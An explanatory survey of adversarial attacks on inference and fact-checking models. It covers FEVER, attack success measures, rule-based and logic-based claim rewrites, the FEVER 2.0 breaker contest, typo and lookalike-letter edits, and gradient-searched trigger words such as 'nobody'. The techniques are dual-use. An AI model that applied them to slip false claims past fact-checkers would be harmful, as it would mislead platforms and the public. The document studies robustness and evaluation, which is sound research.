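# Adversarial claims that keep their true label: attacks on inference and fact-checking models, and how detectable they are

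## Claims, evidence, labels and what counts as a fair attack

Automated fact-checking software judges whether a short statement, called the claim, is true. Most systems compare the claim with written evidence, such as an encyclopedia article or a news report, and return a verdict. Platforms and newsrooms want this software because false claims appear faster than people can check them. People who spread false claims have a reason to evade it. They can do so with an adversarial attack on the claim, rewording it so that the software's verdict changes but the correct verdict stays the same.

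### From inference to fact-checking

The core of the task is natural language inference (NLI), deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "Reign Over Me is a 2007 American drama film" entails that the film is American, contradicts the claim that it was made in 2010, and leaves open whether it won any awards. In fact-checking, the evidence is the first text and the claim is the second, and the three answers become the labels SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NOT ENOUGH INFO. The main difference, as Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues explained in *FEVER* (2018), is that an NLI system receives the first text, usually a single sentence, whereas a fact-checking system has to find it in a large collection.

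Suppose someone posts the claim "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010", an example from *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of a claim into four stages. Claim detection determines whether the claim is specific and important enough to check. The retriever then searches its collection and returns the sentence that dates the film to 2007. The verifier compares the two dates and outputs REFUTES. Finally, some systems write a justification, here explaining that the film came out three years before the claimed date.

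*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the whole fact-checking process as f(c, E(c)) = (y, j), where c is the claim, E(c) is the evidence retrieved for it, y is the verdict and j is the justification. The claim appears twice on the left-hand side because it is both the statement being judged and the search query, so a single rewording can disrupt the search, the comparison with the evidence, or both. This applies to older systems, which search a fixed collection and use a small classifier to reach a verdict, and to newer ones, in which a large language model searches the web and reasons over what it finds.

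### The FEVER dataset

Most experiments on these attacks use FEVER (short for Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims released by Thorne and colleagues. Annotators wrote short claims, each about a single fact, from sentences in the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. They then altered the claims by rephrasing or negating them, swapping in something similar or dissimilar, or making them more specific or more general. In a separate round, annotators who had not seen the source sentence labelled each claim and marked the sentences that justified the label, which are called the gold evidence.

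The labels are relative to Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues avoided the words TRUE and FALSE because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. They also told annotators not to use their own knowledge. "Shakira is Canadian" gets NOT ENOUGH INFO when the only evidence is that she is a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two citizenships. When five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In a further check of 227 examples, the researchers found four wrong labels, so a small share of the labels is wrong even before any attack.

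Finding the evidence was the hard part at first. The original baseline system gave the right label with the right evidence for only 31.87% of test claims, and the right label regardless of evidence for 50.91%. Its verifier scored 80.82% on development claims when it received the gold evidence. Many attack experiments therefore give the verifier the gold evidence, so that retrieval errors cannot cause a wrong verdict. The gold evidence is incomplete, however. *FEVER*'s ordinary annotators found 72% of the sentences that experts without a time limit found, and *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes how the organisers of a later competition added evidence that the competing systems had found.

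Two features of FEVER limit what an attack on it can prove. First, its claims are structurally simple. *CFEVER* (2024), which presents a Chinese counterpart, cites a finding that 87% of them need only one Wikipedia page. Second, the wording of a claim often hints at whether it is true. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on the claims alone, and it classified 81.4% correctly on a test set split evenly between true and false claims. With gold evidence, the figure was 94.3%. A verifier that has learned to rely on wording is an obvious target for attacks that rephrase claims.

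### Why a small change is not enough

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where a researcher adds noise too faint for a viewer to notice and the classifier changes its answer. The picture looks the same, so its correct label hasn't changed. Two different sentences are always distinguishable, and changing a sentence may also change its correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines an adversarial example in text as a change that fools the model and also meets a set of stated constraints. These may concern meaning, grammar, the number of characters changed, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Enforcing them more strictly can make an attack much less successful. When Morris, Lifland and colleagues took a well-known attack that swaps words for synonyms, raised its similarity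 thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

For a fact-checker the constraint that matters most is the label, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to it. Changing two digits turns "made in 2010" into "made in 2007" and a refuted claim into a supported one. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, ran into the same trouble with universal triggers, single words that push many claims at once towards a chosen wrong label. Their search kept turning up negations. Put "none" in front of a supported claim, they observe, and it becomes a claim that the evidence refutes. A verifier that answers REFUTES is then right, although a naive count records it as fooled. (Their detailed results actually list "none" among the words that move supported claims to NOT ENOUGH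 INFO, and "nothing" and "nobody" among those that move them to REFUTES. The objection applies to all three.)

An adversarial example for this task is a claim that the system misjudges even though the attacker's label for it is correct given the evidence.

### Same meaning, same label

Researchers have tried to guarantee that a changed claim keeps its true label in ways that are easy to confuse. The strictest is semantic equivalence, where the new claim means the same as the old one. FEVER's guidelines give the example of changing "Barack Obama toured the UK" to "President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom."

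A rewording can also change a claim's meaning without changing its label. In Leite and colleagues' experiments, a claim that the Malaysian plover's eggs take 50 days to incubate was reworded to say they take approximately one and a half months. The new version is vaguer, but the evidence gives an incubation time of about 30 days, which refutes both.

Some attacks don't start from an original claim. Atanasova and colleagues had a language model write new claims from a piece of evidence, each meant to carry a particular label. The model wrote "Cyprus is a major tourist destination" from a sentence that described Cyprus as a major tourist destination in the Mediterranean. The intended label, SUPPORTS, was correct, but the verifier misclassified the claim.

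The plover and Cyprus claims both have label cohesion, meaning that a rewritten or newly generated claim really has the label the attacker says it has. Semantic equivalence guarantees label cohesion, because two claims with the same meaning must get the same label from the same evidence, but claims with different meanings can also have it. Other papers call much the same property "label-invariance" or "label consistency".

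The changes an attacker can safely make depend on the label. Evidence that supports a claim also supports anything the claim entails, so a supported claim can lose a detail and keep its label. A rewrite of a refuted claim is certain to stay refuted only if it entails the original. Dropping the date from "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010", for example, leaves a true claim. The test used by Cen and colleagues therefore requires every part of the original false claim to follow from the rewrite. Read strictly, this demands more than label cohesion does. It would reject the plover rewrite, which keeps its label, because "one and a half months" does not entail 50 days.

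In Cen and colleagues' film example, the language model Mistral-7B rewrote the false claim to give the correct year, 2007, and added a rumour about filming in 2005. GPT-4.1 kept the year 2010 but attributed it to insider reports. Both rewrites changed the verifier's verdict, but Cen and colleagues accept only GPT-4.1's as a fair attack. Even that is arguable, since a claim about what reports indicate is not quite the same as a claim about when the film was made.

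### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = (claims judged correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) ÷ (claims judged correctly before the attack)

Claims that the system already got wrong drop out, because no attack is needed to make it fail on them. The rate also splits by direction. Evasion makes a false claim pass as true, which is what a spreader of falsehoods wants. Sabotage makes a true claim come out as false, which would suit someone who wants accurate reporting flagged. Here is the calculation for 100 invented claims:

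| | False claims (evasion) | True claims (sabotage) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Judged correctly before the attack | 44 | 46 | 90 |
| Of these, misjudged after it | 11 | 23 | 34 |
| Success rate | 25.0% | 50.0% | 37.8% |

The overall figure of 37.8% describes neither direction well. Real results can be even more lopsided. When Leite and colleagues reworded FEVER claims with randomly chosen persuasion techniques and gave the verifier gold evidence, evasion succeeded 7.0% of the time and sabotage 39.2%. A system with three labels may label a false claim NOT ENOUGH INFO instead of SUPPORTS. That counts towards the ASR if any wrong verdict counts, even though the system has not endorsed the claim.

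The formula counts a success even if the rewrite changed the claim's correct label. Suppose nine of the 34 successes above did so. The verifier was not fooled on those nine, so the corrected rate is 25 out of 90, or 27.8%. Cen and colleagues propose a validity-aware attack success rate, which keeps the same denominator but counts a success only if the rewrite passes their one-way test. In their worst case, Mistral-7B rewrote false claims by removing or weakening details, and the plain ASR against one verifier was 78.40%, while the validity-aware rate was 0.27%. With 375 claims in the denominator, only one of 294 apparent successes passed the test. The automatic test agreed with human judges on 87.5% of a sample of 400 rewrites, so the exact count is unreliable, but an error of that size cannot explain the gap between the two rates.

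Papers also differ in what they count as a fair rewrite. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) requires semantic equivalence. Leite and colleagues deliberately require only that the label stay the same, arguing that persuasion works by changing emphasis and framing. Attack success rates measured under the two rules are therefore not directly comparable.

### What the attacker can see and what the attacker can change

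Success also depends on how much of the system the attacker can observe. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which estimate how replacing each word in the claim would change the model's error. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. If these include scores, the attacker can replace a word, see that confidence in REFUTES has fallen from 0.98 to 0.91, and keep the change before trying another. If the system reports only verdicts, the attacker sees REFUTES again and cannot tell that the replacement helped.

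Bethany and colleagues object that several attacks described as black-box still need scores, which a commercial service may not provide. Such services also limit the number of queries and charge for each one. Bethany and colleagues' own attack uses only verdicts and needs about ten queries. Ou and colleagues refine a claim against a stand-in system, without querying the target, and rely on the result carrying over. Cen and colleagues allow no feedback and only one rewrite per claim for each method.

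Leite and colleagues' experiment shows how much feedback helps an attacker. They rewrote each claim in 15 ways, one per persuasion technique. The evasion rate was 7.0% when the attacker chose a rewrite at random, and 75.9% when the attacker could query the verifier and choose the most damaging one. This second attacker saw the verifier's scores, but verdicts alone would have worked as well, with up to 15 queries per claim, because the attacker needs only one rewrite that changes the verdict.

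Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. A claim-side attack requires control of only the claim's wording, which anyone who writes a post already has, while an evidence-side attack leaves the claim alone and requires control of some of the evidence the system will read. According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022), hiding relevant evidence takes the power to replace existing text, but planting misleading evidence may take only the power to add new text somewhere in the collection. A fair claim-side attack has to preserve the claim's label, because otherwise the system's new verdict may be correct. An evidence-side attack can fairly destroy or falsify the facts that settled the label, since its aim is to stop the system from reaching the verdict that the untampered evidence would give. Ou and colleagues seem too quick to dismiss control over evidence as unrealistic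 for systems that search the open web. Abdelnabi and Fritz point to manipulated Wikipedia entries that survived for years, and an attacker who cannot edit a trusted source can still publish pages elsewhere for a search to find.

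## Rewriting claims by rules, by logic and by hand

The easiest way to know a rewritten claim's label is to make an edit that affects the label predictably. "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is false, since D'Antoni produced the film and Peter Yates directed it. "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt" must then also be false, and "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" must be true. Negation changes the label, but the attacker knows the new one, so a wrong verdict is still a real error. These examples come from *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019), which tested three kinds of automatic rewriting on six FEVER systems: the four best from the first FEVER contest and two baselines.

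### Three early attacks

The first attack exploited the repetitive phrasing of FEVER's claims. Thorne and colleagues looked for the most common patterns in the training data, such as "X is a Y" and "X was directed by Y", and wrote 61 rules that recast them in wording absent from that data. Nineteen rules keep the label, 19 add a simple negation, and 23 combine negation with rewording. One of the combined rules changes "X was directed by Y" to "There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y".

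Such rules work only when their assumptions hold. One rule turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born", which reliably makes a true claim false but cannot make a false claim true, because a person who was not born in Paris was still born somewhere. Another rule turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer", which treats a description as a name.

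The second attack used semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs), an existing method that finds its own rules. It uses a translation model to paraphrase many inputs, looks for paraphrases that change the target model's answer, and extracts general replacements from them, such as "film" for "movie". Thorne and colleagues tried one set of rules that other researchers had derived from a classifier of film reviews, and two sets that they derived themselves from the best FEVER system, one using 1,000 claims and the other using all 9,999 in the development set. The larger run took more than two months and the smaller about a day. In all three sets, the rules often replaced "a" with "the" or deleted "only", which can change what a claim asserts.

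For the third attack, the researchers replaced nouns and adjectives with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and then used a model to translate the sentence into another language and back. The attack often chose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. It also replaced some names with pronouns, leaving claims that nobody could look up because they referred only to "he".

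### Potency and resilience

To compare the attacks, Thorne and colleagues needed a score that would not reward broken claims. They defined the potency of an attack *a* as

Potency(a) = cₐ × average over all systems s of (1 − f(s, a))

Here f(s, a) is the system's score on the altered claims, and cₐ is the share of those claims that are grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's guidelines. They used the FEVER score, which is the share of claims for which a system returns the right label and, unless the label is NOT ENOUGH INFO, the right evidence.

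The six systems averaged 36.84% on the claims made by hand-written rules, with individual scores of 56.36%, 48.85%, 45.25%, 31.53%, 20.72% and 18.32%. The raw potency, which is the average shortfall from a perfect score, is therefore 63.16%. Annotators accepted 89.5% of a sample of about 100 of these claims, so the potency is 0.895 × 63.16% = 56.53%.

| Attack | Raw potency | Correct claims | Potency |
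|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| None (unmodified claims) | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| SEARs from 9,999 FEVER claims | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| SEARs from 1,000 FEVER claims | 53.90% | 55.0% | 29.65% |
| SEARs from film reviews | 47.36% | 50.0% | 23.68% |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

Synonyms with back-translation caused the most errors but ranked last when the score included correctness. Potency includes the mistakes that systems make without any attack, so the other rows should be compared with the row for unmodified claims. By that comparison, the hand-written rules added about 13 points, and every fully automatic method scored lower than the unmodified claims.

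Multiplying by an average is only a rough correction because it assumes that errors are equally likely on sound and faulty claims. A wrongly labelled claim is more likely to produce an apparent error. With back-translation, 66% of the claims were faulty and the systems failed on 65.64%, so in principle the faulty claims could account for every failure. The validity-aware rate of Cen and colleagues avoids this problem by checking each successful attack separately.

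Resilience is the matching score for a system. It averages the system's scores over the attacks and gives more weight to attacks with more correct claims:

Resilience(s) = Σₐ cₐ × f(s, a) ÷ Σₐ cₐ

A system called Transformer scored 56.36% on the rule-based claims, 58.26%, 62.66% and 68.67% on the three sets of SEARs, in the order of the table, and 44.24% on the back-translated claims. Weighting these by 0.895, 0.625, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.34 gives a resilience of 170.69 ÷ 2.91 = 58.66%. This was the highest of the six systems, although Transformer had ranked only fourth on the original task. It did well partly because it labelled most altered claims NOT ENOUGH INFO, and the FEVER score requires no evidence for that label.

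The rules hurt verification more than retrieval. When Thorne and colleagues gave two baseline verifiers the gold evidence, accuracy still fell from 82.38% to 62.56% and from 83.58% to 60.66%. Most retrievers lost only five or six points of recall, since the rules largely reorder words and add common ones that a keyword search ignores. For every system but one, negated claims were harder than claims that kept their label. Thorne and colleagues suspect that the verifiers relied on word overlap, since a negated claim shares nearly all its words with evidence that contradicts it.

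### The FEVER 2.0 contest

The FEVER organisers then opened the problem to other teams. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in three phases. "Builders" submitted fact-checking systems, "breakers" wrote claims to defeat them, and "fixers" tried to correct the weaknesses those claims exposed. Breakers could send 50 claims to the eight systems twice a day and see the resulting FEVER scores. Their final sets had to contain equal numbers of claims with each label, and the organisers checked every claim.

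The winners, from Samsung's research institute in Poland, mixed facts. Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019), in *TMLab*, reasoned that a claim drawing on several sources would be hard to check against any single sentence. They took two Wikipedia pages joined by a link and gave text from both to a modified version of GPT-2, an early language model, together with a handful of words from the second page that it should try to use. The model then wrote a sentence about the subject of the first page. One of its products began "Bydgoszcz is characterized as a medium-sized city in Portugal". (Bydgoszcz is in Poland.)

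This procedure does not determine a claim's label, so two linguists labelled each claim by hand, agreeing on only 58.5% of them. Of the generated claims, 72.6% were refuted and just 4.3% supported, because a model that blends facts from different pages mostly produces false claims. To balance the set, the team wrote supported claims themselves, using tricks such as double negation, comparisons and wordplay ("There is a fashion house with a word meaning 'sweet' in its name."). People wrote a third of the 155 claims the team submitted, so the winning potency of 66.83% is partly due to human writing.

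Kim and Allan, in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, got closer to guaranteeing the label by construction. Their "SubsetNum" claims rest on the inference that if region A lies inside region B, and B is smaller than C, then A is smaller than C. The claim "The area of Nerva, Spain is larger than the area of Madhya Pradesh" is false because Nerva lies in the province of Huelva, which covers 10,148 km², while Madhya Pradesh covers 308,252 km². To work this out, a system needs the page on Huelva, which the claim does not mention. They also wrote claims about matters that Wikipedia describes as unclear and labelled them NOT ENOUGH INFO. Annotators rejected that label for 17 of 20 such claims in the test half. One rejected claim was that Arnold Droz-Farny proved a theorem in 1899. According to Wikipedia, he stated the theorem, but it is unclear whether he had a proof. Largely because of such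 cases, only 64.71% of the team's claims passed inspection, which reduced their potency from a raw 79.66% to 51.54%.

Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020) at Columbia University built the largest and most varied set, described in *DeSePtion*. It has 1,000 claims, most of them made from existing FEVER claims. Some join two claims about the same subject with "and". The joined claim is labelled SUPPORTS if both parts are supported, REFUTES if either is refuted, and NOT ENOUGH INFO otherwise. Multi-hop claims add a detail that has to be checked on a second page. For example, the team added "directed by a Danish screenwriter known for the film Lethal Weapon" to "The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film", so the system also needs the page on the film's director, Shane Black.

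Some rules for rewriting dates always keep a claim's label, but others can change it. Hidey and colleagues replaced "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005", which means the same and so always keeps the label. They also replaced it with "before 2008", which is broader. A supported claim stays supported after that change, but a refuted one may become true. If the event took place in 2005, for example, "in 2001" is false and "before 2008" is true. The hardest claims combined dates with information from a second page. One was that the Indiana Territory's first governor "lived long enough to see it become a state". To check it, a system has to find that the governor was William Henry Harrison, that he died in 1841 and that Indiana became a state in 1816, and then interpret "lived long enough to see" as a comparison of the two dates.

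The contest report of Thorne and colleagues breaks down the results by type of attack, averaged over the eight systems and counting only claims that passed inspection:

| Attack | Right label and evidence | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Number subsets | 0% | 16% |
| Multi-hop claims with dates | 8% | 24% |
| Date changes | 28% | 34% |
| Multi-hop claims | 32% | 52% |
| Mixed facts (generated) | 38% | 41% |

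The order is only approximate because several of these groups are small, with just 24 multi-hop claims with dates and 38 number subsets. The right-hand column is more relevant to whether a false claim would get through. The winners also submitted paraphrases that used words from unrelated articles. No system found the right evidence for the nine that qualified, so under the potency measure the systems failed completely on them, even though 43% of the verdicts were correct.

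All the systems did much worse on the breakers' claims than on ordinary ones. The system with the best ordinary FEVER score, 68.46%, had a resilience of 35.82%. The organisers' simple string-replacement rules reached a potency of 49.68%, not far behind the two lower-placed teams.

Only the Columbia team entered the repair phase, and its resilience rose from 32.92% to 36.61%. The gains were on narrow weaknesses such as date changes, where accuracy rose from 31% to 54% after Hidey and colleagues added a small program that extracts dates and does the arithmetic. For multi-hop claims, they improved the search, which found the right evidence 45% of the time instead of 29%, but accuracy fell from 56% to 34%. They suggest that the model was picking up biases in the claims or the mix of labels instead of comparing claim and evidence. Accuracy on multi-hop claims with dates stayed at 3%.

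More recent language models can produce claims of this sort in bulk, but the quality suffers without linguists to label them. Cen and colleagues prompted several models to rewrite claims using Niewiński's method of mixing facts, Hidey's method of obscuring claims, and other strategies from the literature. Human annotators judged 217 of 420 rewrites invalid, often because they distorted the central fact or changed the subject. Excluding invalid rewrites substantially lowered the success rate in nearly every setting. These results reflect on the automated imitations more than on the original attacks, since the 2019 teams could create new claims, as long as they labelled them correctly, instead of having to preserve existing ones.

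### Broader and narrower words

Synonym-based attacks often fail because they treat related words as interchangeable. Whether a replacement preserves truth depends on the word's position in the sentence. "All the kids run" entails "All the boys run" but not "All the people run", so a narrower word can replace "kids" but a broader one cannot. The reverse is true of "run", since the same sentence entails "All the kids move" but not "All the kids sprint". Logicians call a position upward monotone if a broader word preserves truth there, as with "run", and downward monotone if a narrower word does, as with "kids". Negation turns upward positions into downward ones.

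These regularities belong to natural logic, a way of reasoning directly on the wording of sentences without translating them into symbols. *NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) uses it to attack NLI models. The software starts from a premise and a second sentence, called the hypothesis, whose relation the model has judged correctly. A parser determines whether each word of the hypothesis is in an upward or downward position. WordNet then supplies synonyms, broader words and narrower words, and the software can also insert or delete modifiers, since "tennis balls" is narrower than "balls". A language model discards the least natural candidates. The software tries the rest on the target model. If they all fail, it starts again from the one that most lowered the model's confidence in the right answer, up to 500 attempts.

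Here is one of their pairs:

- Premise: "The purple alien did not throw balls"
- Hypothesis: "The purple alien did not throw tennis balls"

The premise entails the hypothesis. To preserve that, the new hypothesis has to follow from the old one, and because the sentence contains "not", the edit has to make the object or the manner of throwing more specific. The software added "on her cellphone". The result is nonsensical, but an alien that threw no balls also threw no tennis balls on her cellphone, and the model under attack misclassified the pair. Without "not", the hypothesis would no longer have followed from the premise after the same addition. Clare, a rival attack that does not account for monotonicity, changed the premise to "soccer balls" and the hypothesis to "balls". The original label no longer held, because an alien that threw no soccer balls may well have thrown some other kind.

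For contradictions, as for refuted claims, the direction reverses, and the new hypothesis must entail the old one. Zheng and Zhu apply the same rule to neutral pairs, where it can change the label. For example, the premise "A woman is sitting outside" is neutral towards the hypothesis "The woman is reading". The new hypothesis "The woman is reading indoors" entails the old one, as the rule requires, but contradicts the premise.

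A logically valid edit can still produce a bad sentence, so Zheng and Zhu had at least three crowdworkers judge each successful example, and counted a success only if a majority confirmed the intended label. They attacked two small language models trained for inference, BERT and RoBERTa. On SNLI, a standard set of inference pairs, 35.7% of attacks on BERT succeeded by this measure, against 34.5% for the best of five rival attacks. The margin was similarly small on MNLI, a second general-purpose set (39.7% against 37.4%), but much wider on MED, a set written to test monotonicity (56.9% against 47.3%). The logic therefore helps most on sentences that involve monotonicity, and careful synonym replacement does nearly as well on ordinary pairs. The logical attack also needed fewer queries, about 43 per success on SNLI against 58 for the best rival.

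Natural logic also provides edits that flip the label in a known direction. For the premise "A little boy is riding a yellow bicycle across a town square", the software put "It is false that" in front of the hypothesis "the boy's bike is blue", which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment. RoBERTa still predicted contradiction. Successful flips usually took between one and five queries. Zheng and Zhu conclude that models are more vulnerable when the label changes, but the success rates only partly support this. On SNLI pairs, flipping entailment to neutral fooled RoBERTa 56.8% of the time, compared with 36.5% for edits that kept the label and 36.4% for flipping contradiction to entailment.

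All of this work uses sentence pairs given directly to the model, so it doesn't show how the edits would affect a system that has to search for its evidence. Some of the edits would also look odd to any reader. Nobody would post "I can't speak German confidently at all on trampoline", for example, even though it follows from "I can't speak German at all".

### Typos, lookalike letters and other surface edits

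Many attacks change only the surface of the text, which avoids questions of meaning. Liu and colleagues count 38 claim-side attacks in their survey, 22 of which alter characters or words. The largest test of such edits on language models is *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025), a benchmark with 17 kinds of edit to FEVER claims (its text gives the number as 16). The edits include typos, repeated words, contractions such as "didn't", numbers written out as words, letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets, and "leet" spelling, which replaces letters with digits, as in "M3xican". They are random and need no access to the target model, so they are a weak baseline for attacks that choose their words by querying it.

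Mamta and Cocarascu tested a version of BERT trained on FEVER and three small open models from 2023 and 2024, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which are all far behind current models. With a few worked examples in its prompt, Mistral judged 83.8% of unaltered claims correctly. Its accuracy fell to 81.9% with contractions, 78.2% with typos, 74.6% with swapped characters and 69.7% with the heavier setting for lookalike letters. The heavier setting for leet spelling reduced it to 43.0%, and asking Mistral to reason step by step did not help (42.7%). BERT began higher, at 94.0%, and fell to 48.7% under the same leet edits.

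The benchmark's "attack success rate" is the relative fall in accuracy. For Mistral under leet spelling, it is (83.82 − 42.98) ÷ 83.82 = 48.7%. Claims that the model judged incorrectly before the edit but correctly afterwards offset some of the losses, so the attack success rate in the usual sense is at least this high.

Some of the smaller effects are doubtful. BERT's accuracy fell by about 12 points, to between 81.2% and 81.8%, after each of six quite different edits, including contracting "did not", writing numbers as words and repeating a word. Many FEVER claims contain no number and nothing to contract. Such similar drops suggest that the original and altered test sets differ in some other way.

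Even edits this shallow may change a claim's true label. Mamta and Cocarascu treat all the edits as label-preserving, but their example of a synonym edit changes the film title "A good Day to Die Hard" to "A nice Day to Die Hard", and no such film exists. Shuffling a claim's words, which cut Mistral's accuracy to 59.9%, can swap subject and object. Typos and lookalike letters are safer because a reader can usually recover the original claim.

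They are also easier to train against. After Mamta and Cocarascu retrained BERT with altered claims among its examples, it lost 17% of its accuracy under heavy leet spelling instead of 48%. In the examples they print, lookalike letters mostly pushed models towards NOT ENOUGH INFO, which keeps a false claim from being refuted but doesn't get it accepted as true. All three models refuted "Benjamin Franklin was born in 1790" in plain letters but answered NOT ENOUGH INFO when lookalikes disguised his first name.

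## Trigger words and claims generated around them

A universal trigger is a fixed word or short phrase that works on many claims, whereas rules, logic and typos change one claim at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that this makes attacks easier to carry out, because the attacker needs to see inside a model only while searching for the trigger. Anyone can then reuse it, including people who couldn't have found it themselves.

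Their inference experiment used SNLI and three neural networks of the period. They searched for triggers on two of them, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, and kept the third, a variant of Decomposable Attention, out of the search. They then put each trigger in front of the hypothesis, the sentence that plays the part of the claim. For pairs whose correct label was entailment, the networks' accuracy was:

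| Word added | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | Held-out network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.46% | 89.49% | 90.88% |
| "nobody" | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.50% |
| "never" | 1.07% | 0.50% | 0.15% |
| "sad" | 0.50% | 1.51% | 0.71% |
| "championship" | 0.06% | 0.83% | 0.77% |

When "nobody" was added in front, Decomposable Attention labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. The third network was just as easy to fool, although the search had not used it.

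The reverse attack, making contradictions pass as entailment, mostly failed. The five best triggers lowered the networks' accuracy on contradictions from about 85% to between 61% and 80%. Wallace and colleagues suspect that such networks lean towards entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a trigger fixed in advance cannot add words from a premise the attacker has not seen. In fact-checking terms, a single word could make the networks misjudge nearly every true claim, but no word made them accept most false claims.

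### Finding a trigger with gradients

The search looks for the trigger t that makes the wrong label as likely as possible across a whole dataset:

t* = the t that minimises the average, over all inputs x, of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

Here "t; x" is the input with the trigger in front, f is the model, ỹ is the label the attacker wants, and L is the loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to ỹ. Finding a trigger by trying every word in the vocabulary on every input would take a lot of computation, because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and each trial means running the model again.

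The shortcut comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who designed it for swapping single characters. In one of their examples, changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" moved a news story from the category World to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence. The same idea works for whole words. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. Only some lists correspond to real words, but the loss varies smoothly with the numbers, so calculus gives its slope. Let e_a be the embedding of the current trigger, for instance "a", and let g be the gradient of the loss at that point, averaged over a batch of inputs. If the loss were a straight-line function of the embedding, then swapping in another word w would give

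L(e_w) ≈ L(e_a) + (e_w − e_a) · g

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. The term L(e_a) is the same for every candidate, so the most promising word is the one with the lowest value of (e_w − e_a) · g. Computing g takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Scoring each candidate then takes only a few multiplications and additions.

As an invented example, suppose embeddings have two numbers instead of hundreds. The current trigger "a" is at (0.1, 0.2), the loss for REFUTES is 0.9, and the gradient is (−1, 0.5). The candidates are "nobody" at (0.6, 0.0) and "also" at (0.4, 0.4).

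- "nobody": (0.5, −0.2) · (−1, 0.5) = −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6, so the estimated loss is 0.3.
- "also": (0.3, 0.2) · (−1, 0.5) = −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the estimated loss is 0.7.

"Nobody" has the lower estimated loss, so it replaces "a". The estimate can be well off, because the true loss is nonlinear and the embeddings of real words lie far apart. Wallace and colleagues therefore use it only to shortlist words, then measure the actual loss for those words, keep the best and repeat.

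### Why the search finds negations

This objective does not prevent the target label from becoming the correct one. In their experiments on film reviews, Wallace and colleagues barred words such as "amazing", which would make a negative review partly positive. They describe no such ban for inference, where the equivalent words are negations. Ebrahimi and colleagues had already warned that swapping whole words, unlike swapping characters, tends to change the meaning. When they allowed swaps only between close neighbours with the same part of speech, and left function words unchanged, they produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences their classifier had got right.

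Atanasova and colleagues ran the trigger search against a fact-checking model built on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on FEVER claims paired with gold evidence. NOT ENOUGH INFO claims have no gold evidence, so for those they used sentences from a retriever. The three labels allow six directions of attack, such as from SUPPORTS to REFUTES, and the three best triggers for each direction make a list of 18. Eight of them were negations: "nothing" three times, "nobody" twice, "none" once, and "neither" with and without a capital. All eight were used against claims labelled SUPPORTS or NOT ENOUGH INFO.

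The paper measures the damage in F1, which combines precision (the share of claims given a label that deserved it) and recall (the share of claims deserving the label that received it). A perfect score is 1. Putting "nothing" in front of the claims lowered the verifier's F1 on supported claims from .938 to .017. Another word lowered it to .014. The main text attributes that score to a negation, but the appendix gives the word as "only".

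"Only" can also change a claim's label, although it is not a negation. Evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination does not support "Only Cyprus is a major tourist destination". Counting negations therefore understates how many triggers can change a label. When the trigger is a negation, the new label is sometimes unclear. "Nobody Cyprus is a major tourist destination" is ungrammatical, and a strict annotator might refuse to label it.

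The verifier may be reacting to biases in its training data as well as to what these words mean. Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI's hypotheses by how strongly each was associated with a label, and "nobody" came top for contradiction. They then used strongly associated words as triggers instead of searching for triggers. "No" cut Decomposable Attention's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, "naked" to 3.77% and "tv" to 1.45%. "Tv" is not a negation, so the model was responding to a habit of the people who wrote the dataset. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) attributes the habit to convenience, because an annotator who needs a sentence that contradicts "A boy in a large pool" can write "Nobody is in a pool". In the training data examined in that paper, the phrase "nobody is" occurs only with the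 contradiction label.

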